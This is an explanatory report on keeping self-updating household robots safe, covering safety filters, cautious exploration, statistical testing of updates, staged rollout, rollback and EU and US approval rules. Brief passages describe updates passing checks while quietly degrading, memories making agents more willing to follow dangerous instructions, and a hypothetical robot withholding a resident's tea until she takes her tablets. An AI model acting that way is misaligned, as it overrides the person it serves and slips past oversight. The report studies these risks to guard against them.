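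### A limit on speed near people

Real robots don't move in squares. A control barrier function does a similar job for continuous movement, by tying the robot's permitted speed to how close it is to breaking a limit. If the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from a person, the barrier value is

*h* = distance − 0.5 m

and the rule is that *h* may not shrink faster than a fixed rate times *h*. With a rate of 1 per second and a person who stands still, this means

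approach speed ≤ 1 per second × (distance − 0.5 m)

| Distance from the person | Highest approach speed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 |

These limits hold regardless of what the policy has learned. If a robot starts 1.5 m away and always approaches at the highest permitted speed, it is about 0.87 m away after one second and 0.55 m after three, and it never gets as close as 0.5 m.

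A safety filter applies the rule by choosing the permitted movement closest to the one the policy outputs. Suppose the robot is 0.7 m from the woman and its policy outputs a velocity of 0.6 m/s toward her and 0.5 m/s sideways. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can still pass her.

If the woman walks toward the robot, her speed counts too. At 0.7 m the gap may close at no more than 0.2 m/s, so if she approaches at 0.5 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.3 m/s. If the counter is right behind the robot, no movement satisfies the rule, and the filter needs a fallback like the one in Simplex.

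### Limiting how much the robot experiments

A filter doesn't limit how often the robot may try something that is safe but probably worse, such as a slower way of making tea. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in *Conservative Bandits*, using a learner that repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards it doesn't know. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit," slang for a slot machine.) One option is the baseline, the method already in use. At every point, the learner's total reward must be at least 1 − α times what it would have received by always using the baseline. If α is 0.1, the total may never be more than 10% below the baseline's.

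The learner keeps a budget, the amount by which its total exceeds this minimum. Using the baseline adds to the budget, and a bad experiment reduces it. The researchers' algorithm, Conservative UCB, picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate. It tries that option if the budget would stay above zero on a pessimistic estimate, and otherwise it uses the baseline.

Suppose the usual way of making tea earns 0.8 points a morning, and a new way might earn nothing. With α at 0.1, each ordinary morning adds 0.08 to the budget and a complete failure would subtract 0.72, so the robot needs nine ordinary mornings before it can risk one experiment. With α at 0.05 it needs 19, and with α at 0.01 it needs 99. An experiment needs less of the budget once the robot has some evidence that the new way works.

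The price of caution is slower learning. Researchers measure it as regret, the total reward a learner misses by not choosing the best option from the start. The constraint adds regret of the order of

*K* × *L* / (α × μ₀)

where *K* is the number of alternatives, μ₀ is the baseline's average reward, and *L* grows very slowly with time. Halving α therefore doubles the extra regret. The researchers also proved that, apart from the factor *L*, no algorithm can avoid this price in the worst case. Still, the average loss per round shrinks as the learner goes on. In simulations with α at 0.1, the cautious learner eventually did nearly as well as an unrestricted one. *Conservative Contextual Combinatorial Cascading Bandit* (2021) found the same pattern in a more complex problem, where the constraint caused losses for only a limited number of rounds.

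This kind of limit works for slow tea and badly folded towels, but not for injuries. It applies to the total, so after a hundred good mornings the robot could have a very bad one and still be within the limit. The theory also puts every average reward between 0 and 1, so a scald can count as no worse than a morning without tea. A household would need the filter for harm and the budget for inconvenience. It would also have to recalculate the baseline if the old method got worse, for instance because a motor wore out.

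### What the limits miss, and what they cost

Recent experiments with robot arms measured how well filters work and how much they interfere with the task. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) added a filter to π0.5 without retraining the policy. A vision-language model names an object the robot should not touch, cameras track the object, and the filter keeps the gripper, wrist and forearm away from it. The table shows simulated results without and with the filter for four of the six ways the object moved.

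| Movement of the object | Collisions | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides 5 cm | 73% → 25% | 56% → 55% | 24% → 44% |
| Slides 15 cm | 53% → 25% | 65% → 58% | 40% → 49% |
| Slides 30 cm | 46% → 22% | 68% → 65% | 42% → 56% |
| Moves back and forth over 30 cm | 60% → 37% | 69% → 63% | 37% → 52% |

The filter lowered task success by one to seven points. That overstates the loss, because many of the successes without the filter involved hitting the object. The filter raised the rate of success without a collision by 9 to 20 points. On a real arm, the robot touched the object in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

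Filters that reduce collisions can also help a robot complete more tasks. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that protects the robot's whole body and anything it is holding. In simulation, the filter raised the share of attempts without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%, and the robot completed more tasks than it did without the filter. *VLSA* (2025), which describes an earlier filter for the gripper alone, reports a similar benefit and suggests that a robot in a cluttered space has to avoid collisions to succeed at all.

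The mathematics guarantees safety only if the robot's information is right. Agarwal's proof assumes that the object stays still and that the filter has the object's exact position and shape, so Agarwal presents the drop in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee. If no movement satisfies the limits, Agarwal's filter carries out the policy's original command, the opposite of what a Simplex backup would do. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee also holds only if the cameras never underestimate an obstacle's size. In a test with a real robot in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the barrier value briefly fell below zero, and only an extra safety margin prevented a collision.

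Someone also has to write the limit in a form the filter can use. A distance rule would not stop a robot from shutting a lit candle in a cabinet if it moved at an allowed speed. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that accept rules in ordinary language. The filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on two tasks, grabbing and wiping, when the filters worked from images instead of exact positions.

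A limit can also stop a robot from doing its job. A robot that must always stay half a meter from the woman could never hand her a cup, however gentle it learned to be. It would have to put the tea on the table, or its makers would have to write and verify an exception for handing things over.

Whether a filter holds back learning depends on how much it blocks. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that a perfect filter, which blocks only actions after which safety is no longer certain, still lets a robot eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. A stricter filter might lower performance. They tested the idea with a simulated car. With one filter, which looked ahead to check that the car could still reach a safe stop, the car never broke a safety rule during training. It did at least as well as cars trained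 without a filter, and it learned faster on one task. However, a car can nearly always make itself safe by stopping, which isn't true of a robot pouring boiling water.

A policy that learns behind a filter may come to depend on it. Yang, Werner and colleagues showed this in *CBF-RL* (2025) with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting anything. After training with a filter, the robot succeeded 98.8% of the time with the filter on, but only 38.7% with it off. A robot trained and tested without a filter succeeded 51.4% of the time. When training with the filter also penalized the policy for actions the filter had to correct, success with the filter off was 92.7%. A home robot's clean record therefore depends on both the policy and the filter, and loosening the filter amounts to an update even if the policy stays the same.

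## How can a change be tested before the robot adopts it?

Fixed limits can keep a new version of a robot from hitting anyone, but a version that respects every limit may still drop more cups than the old one. To find out, someone has to compare the two versions. Some robots can now do much of this comparison themselves while they work, but most tests include far too few attempts to detect a small decline.

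### A trial during ordinary work

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a system called Robo-COP. (This is not the Zhang team that retested desktop skills.) In Robo-COP, a general-purpose model called the orchestrator writes a short program for each task. The program can use scripted movements or call a VLA, π0.5. The orchestrator also keeps a memory of what has worked.

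The robot collects training examples from its normal work. Software splits each attempt into skills, such as picking up a coffee cup, and two AI judges check each skill. A good pickup counts as an example even if the robot drops the cup later. The first judge reads the program and its output, and the second looks at video frames. In one case, the first judge accepted a grasp that the second rejected because the gripper had closed on empty air.

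A language model then decides whether to train. It must wait until at least 30 attempts have produced usable examples, and its instructions discourage training on tasks the robot already does well. If it decides to train, it names up to four skills that the update should improve.

The candidate then gets a trial of up to 25 attempts at the robot's usual task. For the skills it is supposed to improve, the orchestrator tries the candidate first and falls back on the incumbent or a scripted movement if it fails. A task can therefore succeed even though the candidate failed, so another language model reviews what the candidate itself achieved. The candidate also has to meet two numerical conditions. The first concerns the whole task:

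task success during the trial ≥ incumbent's recent task success − 0.1

The second applies to each skill that an earlier update was meant to improve:

candidate's completion rate ≥ incumbent's completion rate − 0.1

The candidate replaces the incumbent only if it meets both conditions and the reviewer confirms the improvement; otherwise the incumbent stays. The reviewer can end a trial early if the candidate keeps failing, but it can't approve a candidate early.

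The last step is to revise the memory. The orchestrator may have noted that it should grasp red blocks with a scripted movement because the old VLA kept missing them. If it kept following that note, it would never try the new VLA on red blocks, even if the new VLA can grasp them. Robo-COP therefore marks such notes as unverified. It does the same after rejecting a candidate, because the candidate's failures may have led to notes that are wrong for the incumbent.

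Zhang and colleagues tested the system on ten simulated tasks. Each version made 100 working attempts per task and then 50 test attempts with its policy and memory fixed.

| Version | Success while working | Success in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, memory still learning | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| Scheduled updates, adopted unchecked | 70.3% | 65.8% |
| Robo-COP | 73.2% | 73.8% |

Robo-COP rejected 5 of its 12 candidates. Trying them out took up many of its attempts but did not lower its average success while it was working. On three tasks with a real robot arm, it averaged 50.0% success in the final test, compared with 38.3% for the frozen policy.

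All of the gain on the real arm came from one task, where the robot succeeded 14 times in 20 instead of 7. On another task, Robo-COP rejected its candidate after a trial that did little harm. Robo-COP succeeded in 22 of 50 working attempts, compared with 23 for the frozen policy. On the third task, it never trained. When the researchers forced an update there without the check, the robot succeeded 4 times in 20, half as often as without the update.

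Passing the check did not guarantee an improvement. Robo-COP adopted updates on six of the simulated tasks, and on three of those it finished below the frozen policy. On one of the three, taking bananas out of a bin, it scored 72% against the frozen policy's 90%, though the memories had also diverged by then, so the updates may not be the cause. Its largest gain was on a block-sorting task, where it scored 60% against 6%. That gap partly reflects a collapse in the frozen version, which had succeeded 61% of the time while working. Without that task, Robo-COP's average lead shrinks from 9 points to 4.

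The margins help explain how a worse version can pass. If the incumbent succeeds 90% of the time, the candidate needs 20 successes in 25 attempts. A candidate with a true success rate of 80% would reach that 62% of the time, and one at 70% would reach it 19% of the time. The check on earlier skills also excludes any skill the candidate used fewer than five times, so it could miss the loss of a rarely used skill.

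After each adoption, the new version's results become the standard for the next update. Three updates that each lower the score by just under 10 points could therefore take a robot from 90% to just over 60% without breaking the rule. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this kind of decline "bio-creep." In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that did not control the error rate.

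### Requiring evidence of improvement

A stricter rule comes from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*. The user chooses a baseline, such as the incumbent's success rate, and an acceptable chance of error, such as 5%. The system adopts a candidate only if

lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance ≥ baseline

Suppose the incumbent succeeds 95% of the time and the candidate succeeds in 96 of 100 attempts. The 95% lower confidence bound on the candidate's true success rate is only about 91%, so the incumbent stays. Even a candidate that never failed would need 59 successes in a row to pass, close to the rule of three's estimate of 60. This rule rejects a candidate unless it looks clearly good enough, while Robo-COP's numerical conditions reject one only if it looks clearly worse.

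Thomas and colleagues also estimate how well a candidate would do before it runs at all, by reweighting the incumbent's records. Suppose the incumbent takes route A through the kitchen on 80 of 100 mornings and succeeds on 72 of them, and takes route B on the other 20 and succeeds on 19. The candidate would choose A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. Each result on A then counts half, because the candidate would go that way half as often, and each result on B counts three times:

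estimated success = (72 × 0.5 + 19 × 3) / 100 = 93%

For a household, this would mean rejecting some bad updates before the robot tried them with boiling water. But when an attempt involves many choices, its weight is the product of the ratios for every choice. If the candidate were 10% more likely than the incumbent to make each of 100 small movements, that one attempt would have a weight of almost 14,000. The records also have no data on movements the incumbent never makes. The method is therefore better suited to choosing among a few options, as in the paper's real-world example of which advertisement to show a visitor, than to the fine control of a kettle.

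The guarantee also takes a lot of data. In a simulated problem where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, the most rigorous version of the method needed 900 attempts before it could safely improve the policy, or 400 with a safeguard against overfitting. A version that relied on a statistical approximation needed as few as 50. In that problem, every version wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, below the 5% allowed.

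To keep the test fair, Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the data to find a candidate and the rest to test it. If the system had picked the candidate because it did well on the test data, passing the test would mean little.

The choice of baseline also matters. Thomas and colleagues kept the baseline at the original policy's estimated performance. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the same rule to driving but compares each candidate with the current policy, so the baseline should rise as the car improves.

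### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose an update lowers the robot's success rate from 95% to 90%, which doubles its failures. The usual approximation for the number of trials that each version needs is

*n* ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching the fall. The result is 6.18 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 340 trials per version. Smaller declines take many more:

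| Success falls from 95% to | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 75% | about 36 |
| 85% | about 108 |
| 90% | about 340 |
| 94% | about 6,400 |

With one kettle trip each morning, 340 trials of the candidate would take 11 months. Even if the family knew the incumbent's success rate exactly from a long record, the candidate would still need about 150 trials, or five months.

Robot studies rarely come close to these numbers. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) say in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that researchers can typically run only 10 to 60 trials in each setting, because people have to reset the scene and large models respond slowly. With 50 trials per version, a test would detect the fall from 95% to 90% only about a quarter of the time. A result of "no significant difference" would then be weak evidence that the update was safe.

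When both versions are good, most trials reveal little about which is better. If one succeeds 95% of the time and the other 90%, they will both succeed or both fail in about 86% of paired attempts, leaving only 14% to tell them apart. Giving both versions the same starting conditions helps, and *Learning to Compose* (2026) does this for robot programs. Its system also sets the pass mark before each round, so nobody can lower it after seeing the results.

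### How repeated testing lets bad updates through

Each time researchers add trials after an inconclusive result and test again, they raise the chance of a false positive. If they repeat an ordinary two-sided test at five evenly spaced points during an experiment, the false-positive rate rises from a nominal 5% to about 14%.

The same problem arises when a robot keeps proposing updates. Suppose it tests 12 candidates in a year, all slightly worse than the baseline, and each has nearly a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. The 2015 paper had understated this risk, giving an upper limit of twice the error rate of a single test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the limit to the error rate times the number of rounds, which is 60% in this example. Keeping the yearly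 risk below 5% would mean limiting each test's error rate to about 0.4%, so a flawless candidate would need 107 successes in a row instead of 59.

Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated looks at one comparison. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one that works like a series of bets. The evidence starts at 1. After each pair of attempts, the evaluator multiplies it by

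1 + ξ × (candidate's score − incumbent's score)

where ξ, the size of the bet, lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier results. With ξ at 0.5, a win for the candidate multiplies the evidence by 1.5, a loss halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better, the evidence doesn't tend to grow, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every pair and stop as soon as it gets there, which would take eight wins without a loss.

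This test needed up to 70% fewer trials than conventional fixed-size tests. Scores can include partial credit, which usually settles a comparison sooner. For example, a robot that spills a few drops could score 0.8, and one that drops the kettle could score 0. But a sequential test needs many trials to distinguish two nearly equal versions, and running a new test for each candidate still adds to the yearly risk.

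Stricter tests also reject more good updates. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) deliberately created 12 faulty updates for simulated robots. Their check rejected all 12, but it also rejected 22.5% of the sound updates. They note that their choice of threshold nearly guaranteed that the check would catch every faulty update, so the share of sound updates rejected is the more informative figure.

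Their safety shield cut violations by 98% to 100% on five of six tasks, but it blocked so many movements that the robot never completed any task. Tests therefore need to measure task completion as well as safety, because a robot that stands still would pass a test that counts only accidents.

### Learning from many robots

A fleet can gather evidence much faster than one household. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots practiced the same task and pooled their results. The robots first learned from human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or failure. When a robot failed, the software looked for similar moments in successful attempts by any robot and trained the policy more heavily on those. The updated policy then went back to the fleet.

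Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers tested each policy 120 times, on two robots that had not supplied any training data. Those trials are enough to establish a gain of this size, but two robots are too few to show much about how performance varies across a fleet. Each robot completed a packaging attempt about every four minutes, so 96 robots could complete 340 trials in less than 15 minutes.

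*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to speed up learning. When a robot fails, an AI system examines the video, identifies the likely cause and rebuilds the scene in simulation. It then varies the details that seem to have caused the failure, such as the position of a bowl, and the policy trains in 256 simulated scenes at once before returning to the real robot. Under the kinds of conditions that had caused failures, average success on four tasks rose from 26.25% to 90%.

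The evidence for smaller improvements in F4R is weaker. Over three rounds of failure and retraining, success at stacking bowls rose from 30% to 80%, then to 90% and 95%. Each setting had 20 real trials, so the rise from 90% to 95% is only one more success. The AI system's first diagnosis was also wrong in 11 of 80 cases, so some practice may target the wrong cause.

The rebuilt scenes could also serve as a test that every later version has to pass. In comparisons across eight tasks, policies that did better in simulation generally did better in reality, but the match was loose (a correlation of 0.76). A simulator could therefore screen out poor candidates, but the final decision needs real trials. Some of these need to take place in altered scenes, because robots can lose skills there that they keep in familiar ones.

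When robots share an update, any faults in it spread to all of them. Suppose an update adds one spilled kettle per 1,000 trips. A household with one trip a day would see an extra spill about once in three years and would probably never connect it with the update. If 10,000 such households received the update overnight, there would be about ten extra spills a day among them.

A fleet average can also hide a serious fault in a few homes. If a change raised the success rate from 95% to 96.7% in most homes but lowered it to 60% in the 2% with an unusual stove, the average would still rise to about 96%.

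### Releasing an update in stages

Engineers can limit the damage from a shared fault by giving an update to a few robots first. Software companies call this a canary release. In the example below, a company has 10,000 robots that each carry a kettle once a day. The figures in the third column are for a new version that spills on 1% of trips. The last column gives the highest spill rate that would still be plausible if nobody saw a spill.

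| Homes with the update | Trips in a week | Spills if the rate is 1% | Upper limit after no spills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 700 | 7 | 0.43% |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 70 | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 70,000 | 700 | 0.004% |

A company that stopped after the first week would have caused about seven spills instead of 700. But the first 100 homes need to include the awkward ones, or the update could do well there and fail elsewhere. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software agents, suggests basing the standard of evidence on an update's "blast radius," meaning how much it could affect.

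Staged release depends on the robots running the same version. A robot that has learned for six months in one kitchen may differ from every other robot, and then no other home can try its next update first. The robot can still introduce the change gradually by task, carrying an empty kettle first, then cold water, and boiling water only after many successes. The cold-water trips will reveal clumsy movements but not problems caused by steam or a hot handle.

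Approval should also remain provisional, since some faults appear only after release. Qin and colleagues deployed their 12 faulty updates to test whether a monitor would detect the drop in performance. It detected nine, and the three it missed all came from the same simulation run, so certain conditions may prevent the monitor from detecting such drops.

### Update logs and rollback

To trace a fault to an update, people need a record of which version was running when the fault occurred. The fleet system attaches a version number to every action it sends to a robot. *RegenHarness* (2026) requires each proposed change to include a note identifying the affected part, the records that prompted the change, its intended effect and the version to restore if the change fails. *RoboLineage* (2026) keeps a similar record for policies, including the test evidence, gaps in the testing and the approvals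 required. Its system recommends whether to release the update, hold it, roll it back or collect more data, and a human operator confirms any release or rollback.

Rolling back a bad update restores the earlier software but not necessarily the earlier behavior. Qin and colleagues point out that a restored skill may no longer suit its surroundings, which can change while the newer version is in use. For instance, if the gripper has worn down in the meantime, the old grip may be too weak.

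The bad version's attempts could also still be among the robot's training examples, and the next candidate would learn from them. Its failures may have changed the notes in the robot's memory too, which is why Robo-COP reviews those notes after rejecting a candidate. A log that links each example and note to a version would let engineers find and remove the ones that came from the bad version.

Physical effects are harder to reverse than software changes. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that rolling back software does not repair a damaged object. It does not heal a scald either, so being able to roll back a change is a poor reason to test it less when people could get hurt.

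Rollback can also surprise people. Suppose a new version carries the kettle past the woman's right side instead of her left, and after a month she has learned to keep that side clear. If the company restores the old version overnight because of a fault in another task, the robot will pass on her left the next morning while she expects it on her right. Someone needs to tell her before she makes tea, because the robot has changed again for her even though the engineers already know the old version.

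## Who must approve a robot that changes itself?

Even after a company tests an update and prepares to undo it, someone must decide whether the changed robot may work in a person's kitchen. That could be the company, an outside assessor, a regulator or the resident. Regulators have three main options: certify a fixed version and recertify after each major change, approve a plan of permitted changes in advance, or supervise the robot for as long as people use it.

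### Certifying a frozen version

If a machine stops learning before its assessment, the test results apply to the machine people will use. Aviation authorities favor this approach because a rare fault in an aircraft can kill hundreds of people. 2024 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency covers only machine-learning models that have stopped learning by the time of approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service.

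Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, explains why learning machines fit badly into this tradition. Safety engineers assume well-defined working conditions and a deterministic system, which always responds to the same input in the same way. They also usually rely on a human, such as a pilot using an autopilot, to take over as a last resort. An 84-year-old woman can't take over from a robot carrying a full kettle.

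Freezing also slows learning. If each assessment took three months, the care robot could adopt at most four new versions a year, each based on experience at least three months old.

Assessors also need a standard to test against. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025, but it doesn't cover consumer products. ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively, such as two-legged humanoids, was still in preparation that year. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reported in October that the rules for humanoids working without fences were far from ready. Humanoids are also harder to stop safely, because cutting the power, which makes most robot arms safe, could make a humanoid fall on the person beside it.

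### Which machines need outside assessment in the EU

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), applies from January 20, 2027. It requires makers to have a notified body, an independent assessor such as TÜV SÜD, assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. Machines with such systems built in also need this assessment, but it covers only those systems. The notified body can examine the maker's quality system, a sample of the design or each machine.

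A safety function protects people from a risk, so a filter that learns how close the robot may come to the woman would need outside assessment. If the filter is fixed and only the kettle-carrying skill learns, the maker can probably do the assessment. This gives makers another reason to keep safety filters fixed. It is less clear whether outside assessment is needed if the robot's careful handling is all that prevents a scald. The regulation also doesn't define "self-evolving," so it is uncertain whether a network that learned before sale and then stayed the same would count.

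These rules might not apply to a home robot at all. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, and it is not settled whether a care robot is a household appliance.

The regulation seldom requires a new assessment when a robot changes after sale. A change is a "substantial modification" only if the maker did not foresee or plan it, and if it adds a hazard or raises a risk that calls for new guards or protective devices, or for measures to keep the machine stable or strong. If the robot teaches itself a faster way to carry the kettle, the change would probably not count, because the maker planned for it to learn, though perhaps not to learn this, and a guard is unlikely to be the remedy for a spill.

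The maker has to rule out dangerous changes in advance. Its risk assessment must cover the hazards it can foresee from the way it intends the robot to evolve. The design must prevent any change to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during learning, and the robot must not act beyond its "defined task and movement space." These requirements are hard to meet because nobody can yet predict everything a large network will do after retraining. Under the regulation, if the state of the art puts some objectives out of reach, the maker must come as close as possible.

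The robot must also keep a log of its safety software versions for five years and records of that software's safety decisions for one year. Authorities can ask for both, but the regulation gives the household no right to see them. But the robot must show which software it needs to operate safely, so the woman's daughter could at least find out that the version had changed.

### Approving changes in advance

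The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on learning after sale, but most of them no longer apply directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, removed machinery from the Act's main regime and postponed the rules for high-risk AI.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
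| December 2, 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses, such as some biometric systems |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices |
| By August 2, 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation |

The European Commission still has to write those new requirements, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that their effect will depend on the details. Until then, the AI Act matters most directly for a robot that counts as a medical device. The care robot might count as one if its maker sold it to manage the woman's treatment.

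The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the Act's rule that predates the July amendments, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the maker determined it in advance and documented it for the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new software architecture and a new purpose as examples of changes that do require a new assessment. A robot could therefore learn a better grip under its original approval if the maker had planned and documented that change, but it would need a new assessment to redesign its network or be used for nursing.

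Many cases fall between these, and the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over to machinery also excludes Article 43. A factory robot and a medical robot could face different rules for the same kind of learning.

The European Commission's *Article 15* also imposes a duty concerning feedback loops, in which a system's output influences its later input. Suppose the robot mistakes one white tablet for another and stores the picture as a correct example. The next time it sees that tablet, it will be more confident and still wrong. Makers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into the system, and must deal with any loops that remain. The article sets no numerical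 limit, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness. This duty is among those the Commission must carry over to machinery, and future EU aviation rules on AI safety components must take it into account.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed working model of advance approval. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application each time. Guidance that the agency finalized in December 2024 recommends that a plan contain three parts:

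- A description of the changes, including whether they will happen automatically and whether they will be the same on every device.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

One early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020 along with a plan for future modifications. It guides medical staff without specialist training as they take ultrasound images of the heart. It is very different from a robot that learns alone in a kitchen, because it gives advice while a person holds the probe.

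A plan covers only changes that the maker can describe and test in advance, so it cannot cover a skill that nobody expected the robot to learn. The changes generally also have to stay within the device's intended use. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker itself tests each update. An update could meet an overall pass mark while shifting errors to cases where users had learned to trust the device, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

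### Supervising the robot in use

The main argument for continuous supervision is that some faults appear only after approval. The AI Act's preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes monitoring after sale as key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that keep learning. Makers must also report serious incidents. US regulators rely partly on continuous supervision for robotaxis, as their query into Waymo's recall shows.

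Koetsier cites a similar argument from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who says a robot company earns trust by showing that it keeps learning from unexpected situations and failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in this view, but Cass is right that a polished demonstration shows little about how a robot handles rare events. Cass also thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in the data systems they would need.

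Supervision can replace approval only if the supervisor can spot the errors that matter. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time would still make 100 mistakes a day. Most would be trivial, and no regulator could review them all.

In a pilot program that ended in 2022, the FDA explored judging software companies on their general quality and then monitoring their products in use. It concluded that the approach would need new legislation.

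### What a household can approve

A household can't judge whether retraining a network has made it less reliable, so outside experts are better placed to check what Mayer, Davis and Schoorman call the robot's ability. But the woman can judge whether she wants the robot to pass on her right, enter the bathroom, record her in the kitchen or tell her daughter when she skips a meal, and she has a better claim than the experts to decide whose interests the robot should serve.

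Rueß notes that a robot that follows its companion's intentions may not follow other people's, and that these intentions may conflict. If a daughter wants the robot to report when her mother misses her tablets and the mother does not, requiring "human authorization" doesn't settle the matter until someone decides whose authorization is needed.

One proposal would require a person to authorize any change a robot makes to its goals, model structure or body, but let it make smaller changes alone. This division is sensible. Feng and colleagues observe that agents still lack stable constraints for deciding when to switch or create tasks, and the AI Act's examples of a new purpose and a new architecture are similar to the changes that would need authorization.

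The proposal would also keep the number of requests down. If the robot asked about every new memory and adjustment, it might make ten requests a day, or 3,650 a year. If one in 1,000 was harmful, the woman would see three or four harmful requests a year, and she would probably approve them out of habit. One request a month about a new goal or a new gripper would be much easier to consider properly.

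But a small change can be dangerous too. Harmless memories made agents more willing to carry out dangerous instructions, and ordinary retraining erased old skills, even though the agents' goals, structure and bodies stayed the same. Whether a robot must ask before changing itself should therefore also depend on what the change could do. The woman should hear about a note that lets the robot clear the table without asking, because it affects her control over her home.

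Her permission also has limits. If she agrees to let the robot give her injections, that doesn't make the robot competent to give them, and the maker still has a duty to keep it within its defined task.

### If the robot learns to handle medicines

Suppose the robot first brings the woman only her tea, then learns to bring her tablets too. Under the first approach, an assessor would certify one version for the job. The assessor would need about 30,000 deliveries without an error to be 95% confident that the robot brings the wrong tablet less than once in 10,000 deliveries. At three deliveries a day, that would take 27 years in one home, so the maker would have to use a test bench or a fleet of identical robots. The network that recognizes the tablets would then have to stay frozen. If the same network were also used for towels, retraining it on towels would put the certificate in doubt. The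 robot would also struggle to recognize the tablets whenever the pharmacy changed its packaging.

A plan approved in advance would allow more learning. This one is invented:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| A new grip for a different bottle | 300 test grasps without a drop |
| Recognizing new packaging | A pharmacist confirms the match |
| Bringing the tablets at a different time | The time is within the prescribed hours and the woman agrees |
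| Skipping or replacing a dose | Only on the prescriber's instructions |
| Handling another person's medicines | A new assessment |

The 300 grasps would show only that the robot drops the bottle less than about 1% of the time. That may be good enough for a closed plastic bottle, but choosing the right tablet would need a much stricter test.

Under continuous supervision, the maker would compare each delivery with the prescription and stop the robots if errors increased. With 10,000 homes and three deliveries a day in each, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about 21 errors a week. If a shared update doubled that rate, the maker should notice within a week or so. But if only this woman's robot had learned something harmful, the maker would be very unlikely to detect it from the fleet's figures before she took the wrong tablet.

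The approaches work better together. The check that matches tablet, dose and person could stay frozen, the robot could learn to grip bottles under a plan, and the maker could monitor every delivery. The woman would still need a way to object to changes that error counts would miss. For example, the robot might start withholding her tea until she had taken her tablets, while still making every delivery correctly.
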